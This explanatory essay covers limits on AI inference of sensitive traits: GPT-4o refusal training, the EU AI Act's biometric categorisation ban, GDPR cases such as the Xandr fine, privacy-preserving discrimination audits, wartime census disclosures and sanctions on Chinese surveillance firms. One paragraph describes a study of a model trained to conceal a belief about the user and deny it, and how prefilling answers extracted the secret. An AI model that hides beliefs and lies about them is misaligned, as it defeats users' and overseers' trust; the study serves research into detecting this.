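Developers train language models that can process pictures to decline certain questions, because these models have no separate gender or religion tag to delete. According to its 2024 report on GPT-4o, which handles text, pictures and speech, OpenAI trained the model to refuse to guess a speaker's race, religion or sexual preference from their voice, and to hedge when answering questions about accents. This training raised the share of test questions the model handled properly from 60 to 84 per cent, so it still failed about one in six. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 also forbids customers from using its models to infer people's sensitive attributes from biometric data.

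Stopping image-reading models from describing people at all would be a poor solution. When OpenAI tested its first such model with blind people in 2023, some of them wanted to know what the people they met looked like. But if a model describes a man's turban and beard, most readers can guess his religion even if the model doesn't name it.

A refusal also does not remove the model's ability to infer the trait. The image models in *Physiognomy Revisited* refused to identify who looked gay, but they would usually draw a gay-looking face. In 2021, OpenAI's researchers found that race could also be inferred using CLIP, a model they had trained to match pictures with captions. A simple classifier using CLIP's internal numbers agreed with the race labels in the FairFace collection for about 93 per cent of faces. OpenAI published the model, so anyone could repeat this.

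*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that researchers trained to act as if it knew the user was a woman, but to deny knowing this when asked. The researchers could often extract the secret by writing the first few words of the model's answer and letting it continue. People who run a model on their own computers can try this method, because they can always write the start of its answers. The experiment does not show how often ordinary models keep such secrets, since this one was trained to do so.

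A persecutor may not need an AI model to infer anything. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a user, probably linked to a Chinese government body, who had asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare travel bookings with police records. Training a model to refuse questions about photographs would not prevent this, because the model could help write such a proposal without seeing any. OpenAI found the user by monitoring accounts, but it could not have done so if the user had run an open Chinese model.

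### The European ban on inferring sensitive traits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act forbids selling or using AI systems that sort people by biometric data, such as the shape of a face or the sound of a voice, to infer their race, politics, religion or philosophy, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* breaks the rule into five conditions, all of which must be met before the ban applies. Somebody must sell or use an AI system, and that system must do biometric categorisation, categorise individuals, rely on their biometric data and infer one of the listed traits.

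These conditions exclude much of the software described in earlier sections.

| What the software does | Banned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Infers sexual orientation from photographs to choose advertisements | Yes | It meets all five conditions |
| Estimates a shopper's sex or age | No | Neither trait is on the list |
| Detects headscarves or turbans | No | Clothing is not biometric data |
| Guesses religion from names on a voter roll | No | Names are not biometric data |
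| Estimates the ethnic make-up of a crowd | No, if it singles nobody out | It does not categorise individuals |
| Matches a marcher's face to an official photograph, as Hungary's Pride law allows | No | This is identification |

The ban lists fewer traits than the Act's own description of biometric categorisation. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 16*, which reproduces part of the Act's introduction, also mentions sex, age, language and membership of a national minority. The ban names none of these, nor does it name disability or gender identity. A court would probably treat an alarm that detects Uyghurs as inferring race, but it is less clear whether the ban would protect a minority defined mainly by its language.

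The ban also has an exception for police. It does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The first part has ordinary uses, such as sorting seized pictures by tattoos or hair colour to find an abused child. The second part has no obvious limit. If courts read it broadly, police could label people by ethnicity from live cameras without breaking the ban, the use that has caused most concern in China. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the exception as covering only lawfully acquired data. A separate law also prohibits European police from profiling that leads to discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity or religion.

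The Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes. It also does not stop a European company from selling a banned system to a police force outside the EU.

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, but authorities could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the EU's own data protection supervisor share enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Several countries were late in choosing their authorities. By 17 June 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had designated both required kinds of authority, and six had designated none, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks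 the law.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the October 2026 test of the new powers, which did not involve face classifiers. There appears to be no public case of anyone being fined for inferring a sensitive trait from biometric data. The ban may have deterred some companies from offering such software in Europe, but nobody has measured this.

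The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026 but kept its ban on biometric categorisation unchanged. It also allowed more organisations to use group data to find discrimination. Previously, only developers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, could do this under the Act. Now organisations that use those systems may do so too, as may developers and users of other AI systems.

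They may process sensitive data only if no other data would do, including synthetic or anonymised data. They must restrict access to the data, use safeguards such as replacing names with codes, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias. They may not let other parties see it, which could cause difficulty for schemes like Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, in which an outside partner judges guests' race.

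### Checking for discrimination without a list of members

To check how an organisation treats a group, an auditor does not necessarily need to know who belongs to it. Three methods make use of this, and one invented example can illustrate them all.

A lender receives 4,000 loan applications and does not ask about ethnicity. An auditor uses surnames and addresses to estimate each applicant's chance of belonging to a minority, and finds that the applicants fall into four sets.

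| Applicants | Chance that each belongs to the minority | Expected members | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 900 | Refused all |
| 1,000 | 60% | 600 | Refused all |
| 1,000 | 30% | 300 | Accepted all |
| 1,000 | 20% | 200 | Accepted all |

The auditor estimates that the lender refused 1,500 of the 2,000 applicants who were members, or 75 per cent, and 500 of the 2,000 who were not, or 25 per cent. If the auditor had labelled everybody with a chance above 50 per cent as a member, the estimated refusal rates would have been 100 per cent for members and zero for everybody else. Keeping the probabilities gives a better estimate and avoids declaring that any particular person belongs to the group.

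The estimate is correct here because the lender treated everyone within each set alike. If the lender had singled out minority applicants within the sets, the true gap would be wider than the estimate.

The US tax authority, the IRS, does not record race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) used this kind of method in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The range reflects uncertainty about which taxpayers were Black. The IRS said that its own initial findings supported the result, and it promised changes. This is good evidence that researchers can find a large disparity without anyone's race being recorded in their file. But during the work, a researcher's computer holds names beside estimated races, and a thief could use those estimates to search for people by race.

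The second method lets people state their own group without trusting any one organisation with the answer. Suppose an applicant's phone records a 1 for a member of the minority and a 0 for anyone else. To hide a 1, the phone picks a random number below 10,000, say 3,700, then sends 3,700 to one organisation and 6,301 to another. The two numbers add up to 10,001, and subtracting 10,000 leaves the answer, 1. For a 0, the second number would have been 6,300. Neither organisation learns anything from its own number, because every number is equally likely.

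The lender then tells both organisations which applicants it refused. Each adds up its own numbers for those applicants and publishes the total. When the auditor adds the two totals and removes the multiples of 10,000, the result is 1,500, the number of refused members. Meta said in 2022 that it would use a similar system to study how Instagram treats people of different races. A polling company would collect the answers, and outside institutions would hold the pieces.

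The two organisations could undo this protection by combining their numbers, and a court or government could order them to do so. Putting them in different countries makes this harder. A dishonest lender could also learn a person's group by asking for the total for a list containing only that person. Requiring longer lists is not enough, because the lender could ask about 101 people, ask again with one of them removed, and subtract the second total from the first.

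Adding statistical noise prevents this. Before publishing a total, the auditor adds or subtracts a random amount, averaging 10 in this example. The 1,500 might become 1,492, which changes the refusal rate from 75 per cent to 74.6. The gap between the groups is still obvious, but subtracting one noisy total from another no longer reveals one person's answer.

Differential privacy is a formal version of this idea. For any possible published result, it requires that

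probability with the person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without it

and the same with the two probabilities exchanged. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. For a simple count, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, so noise of 10 corresponds to an ε of 0.1. One person's data can then make any result at most about 11 per cent more likely. Every further question weakens the protection, so the auditor has to limit how many people may ask. Small groups also become hard to study. If a branch had four minority applicants and refused three, noise of 10 would make the total useless.

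The US Census Bureau used a more complicated version for its 2020 census. For the figures used to draw voting districts, it set ε at 19.61. That allows a ratio of more than 300 million in the worst case, though the practical risk to most people is much smaller. The bureau accepted this weak formal guarantee because it wanted accurate counts for small areas.

Adding random noise to counts of a group's members hides individuals but still shows which neighbourhoods the group lives in, since a total of 490 identifies a district as clearly as one of 500. In 2022, Andrus and Villeneuve described privacy-preserving methods of checking for discrimination as still very experimental and not commonly used. They added that most efforts to collect sensitive data must link it to individuals at some stage.

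### Rules on passing data to others

The GDPR, Europe's general data protection law, restricts the use of data that reveals traits such as ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, whether or not a label came from a face. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent. The EU's highest court has interpreted "reveals" broadly. A Lithuanian law required some people in public roles to declare their interests online, including their partner's name. In 2022 the court held that publishing the name could reveal sexual orientation indirectly, so the GDPR's restrictions applied. It applied similar reasoning to Meta in 2023.

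Norway's data protection authority used this approach in October 2026 against Xandr, an advertising technology company owned by Microsoft. When someone opens an app that carries advertising, software may auction the ad space and send out data about the user to attract bids. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), the data Xandr handled included the fact that a person was using Grindr, their advertising number and their internet address.

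The authority treated the fact that someone used Grindr as data about their sexual orientation. Xandr had relied on the consent that Grindr collected from users. That consent was invalid, and the authority held that Xandr should have checked its validity itself. The ruling covers the kind of data that exposed Jeffrey Burrill in the United States, where no general law like the GDPR applied.

The case also shows how slowly such protection works, since the fine came six years after the Norwegian Consumer Council complained in 2020. *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Xandr deleted Grindr records during the investigation. The authority calculated the maximum fine from Xandr's own turnover, which limited it to €20 million. The usual limit for a very large company is four per cent of turnover, which for Microsoft would have been billions.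 A fine may discourage other companies, but it cannot retrieve data that bidders have already received.

The law may change. A European Commission draft leaked in November 2025 would have limited the strictest protection to data that directly reveals a sensitive trait, which could have excluded data showing that someone uses Grindr. The Commission dropped this limit from its published proposal. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026, which keeps the existing definition of personal data. They still had to negotiate the final text.

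### The American census in wartime

The United States had a law and a public promise protecting the answers people gave to its 1940 census. In his proclamation, President Franklin Roosevelt told people that answering could not harm them and that they need not fear disclosure. In several papers, the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer have traced what happened to that promise after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

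The Census Bureau began publishing figures on Japanese Americans within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Its director, J. C. Capt, told advisers in January 1942 that the law prevented him from giving out information on individuals. But he said that if the army found people missing from an area, he would give it further means of checking on them. The block counts described in the previous section did not break the law, because they contained no names.

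In March 1942 Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let the government share individual census answers for use in the war. In August 1943 the Treasury, which ran the Secret Service, asked for a list of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The Census Bureau supplied details of 79 people about a week later. Seltzer and Anderson found the correspondence in the Commerce Department's files and published it in 2007. Until then, the bureau had maintained that it never released names.

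No known record shows what the Secret Service did with the 79 names, so they are evidence that the safeguard failed, but not that anyone suffered as a result. The block counts contributed to the forced removal, mainly by saving the army time, but the army might have managed without them. Many of the immigrants had already registered as foreigners under a 1940 law, neighbours generally knew who was of Japanese descent, and army notices ordered people to report for removal.

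Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records in an emergency, when the group concerned most needed it, so the names were obtained legally. The suspension lasted until 1947, and people who had answered truthfully in 1940 could not withdraw their answers.

A US Census Bureau employee who reveals someone's census answers can face five years in prison. In 2010 the Justice Department concluded that the Patriot Act, the main anti-terrorism law passed after the September 2001 attacks, did not override this protection, but Congress could still pass a law that does. Published totals also remain available. In 2004 it emerged that the bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security tables, based on public data, showing how many Arab Americans lived in each ZIP code. The department said it wanted to know which airports needed signs in Arabic.

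Deleting answers protects people against a change of government more reliably than a promise does, because a new law cannot bring back answers that nobody kept. A census office needs the answers to produce its statistics, so it cannot delete everything immediately, but it can separate names from answers early and destroy the link between them. It can also leave a question out, but it then loses the information described in the previous section.

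### Cutting off the suppliers

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List because of abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Exporters need a licence to send American goods to anyone on the list. Twenty of the 28 were police bodies in Xinjiang, and the other eight were companies, including Hikvision, Dahua and the face recognition companies Megvii and SenseTime.

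Hikvision continued to grow after the listing. Its revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to 83 billion in 2022, although its profit fell by nearly a quarter in 2022. China's weak economy contributed to that fall, and trade restrictions may have too. The company also kept using American parts. The December 2022 Hainan contract described earlier covered cameras with both Uyghur detection and Nvidia chips.

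SenseTime got around a US investment ban within weeks. In December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in the company, citing patent applications for software that could pick out Uyghurs. SenseTime postponed its share sale in Hong Kong, found other investors, and raised about $740 million before the end of the month, almost as much as it had first planned.

Narrower measures may have had more effect. In March 2023 the Commerce Department listed five Hikvision subsidiaries that ran surveillance projects in Xinjiang, and the *Financial Times* reported in December 2024 that the company had wound down those subsidiaries' work there. This is some of the better evidence that pressure changed a supplier's behaviour, but investors and other governments had also criticised the company, so American restrictions were not the only pressure. The evidence also does not show that police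 there lost their cameras or stopped using them.

The government documents that C4ADS studied show that surveillance projects in Xinjiang still specified American and Taiwanese technology despite the restrictions. This included chips, like those in the school contract described earlier, that were too weak to need an export licence. Export controls on chips mainly aim to slow China's most advanced AI and military work, but a system that tracks students around a school can run on much weaker chips.

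The other gap concerns subsidiaries of sanctioned companies. The US government has sanctioned the telecommunications company China Telecom, but its Xinjiang subsidiary still runs at least four data centres in the region. The subsidiary also has contracts with the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that is also under sanctions.

These documents record what buyers asked for, so they do not prove that American companies delivered anything or broke the law. C4ADS recommends adding China Telecom and its provincial subsidiaries to the Entity List, and checking where sensitive equipment ends up after export. For such checks in China, American officials need the cooperation of the Chinese government, which runs the surveillance in Xinjiang.
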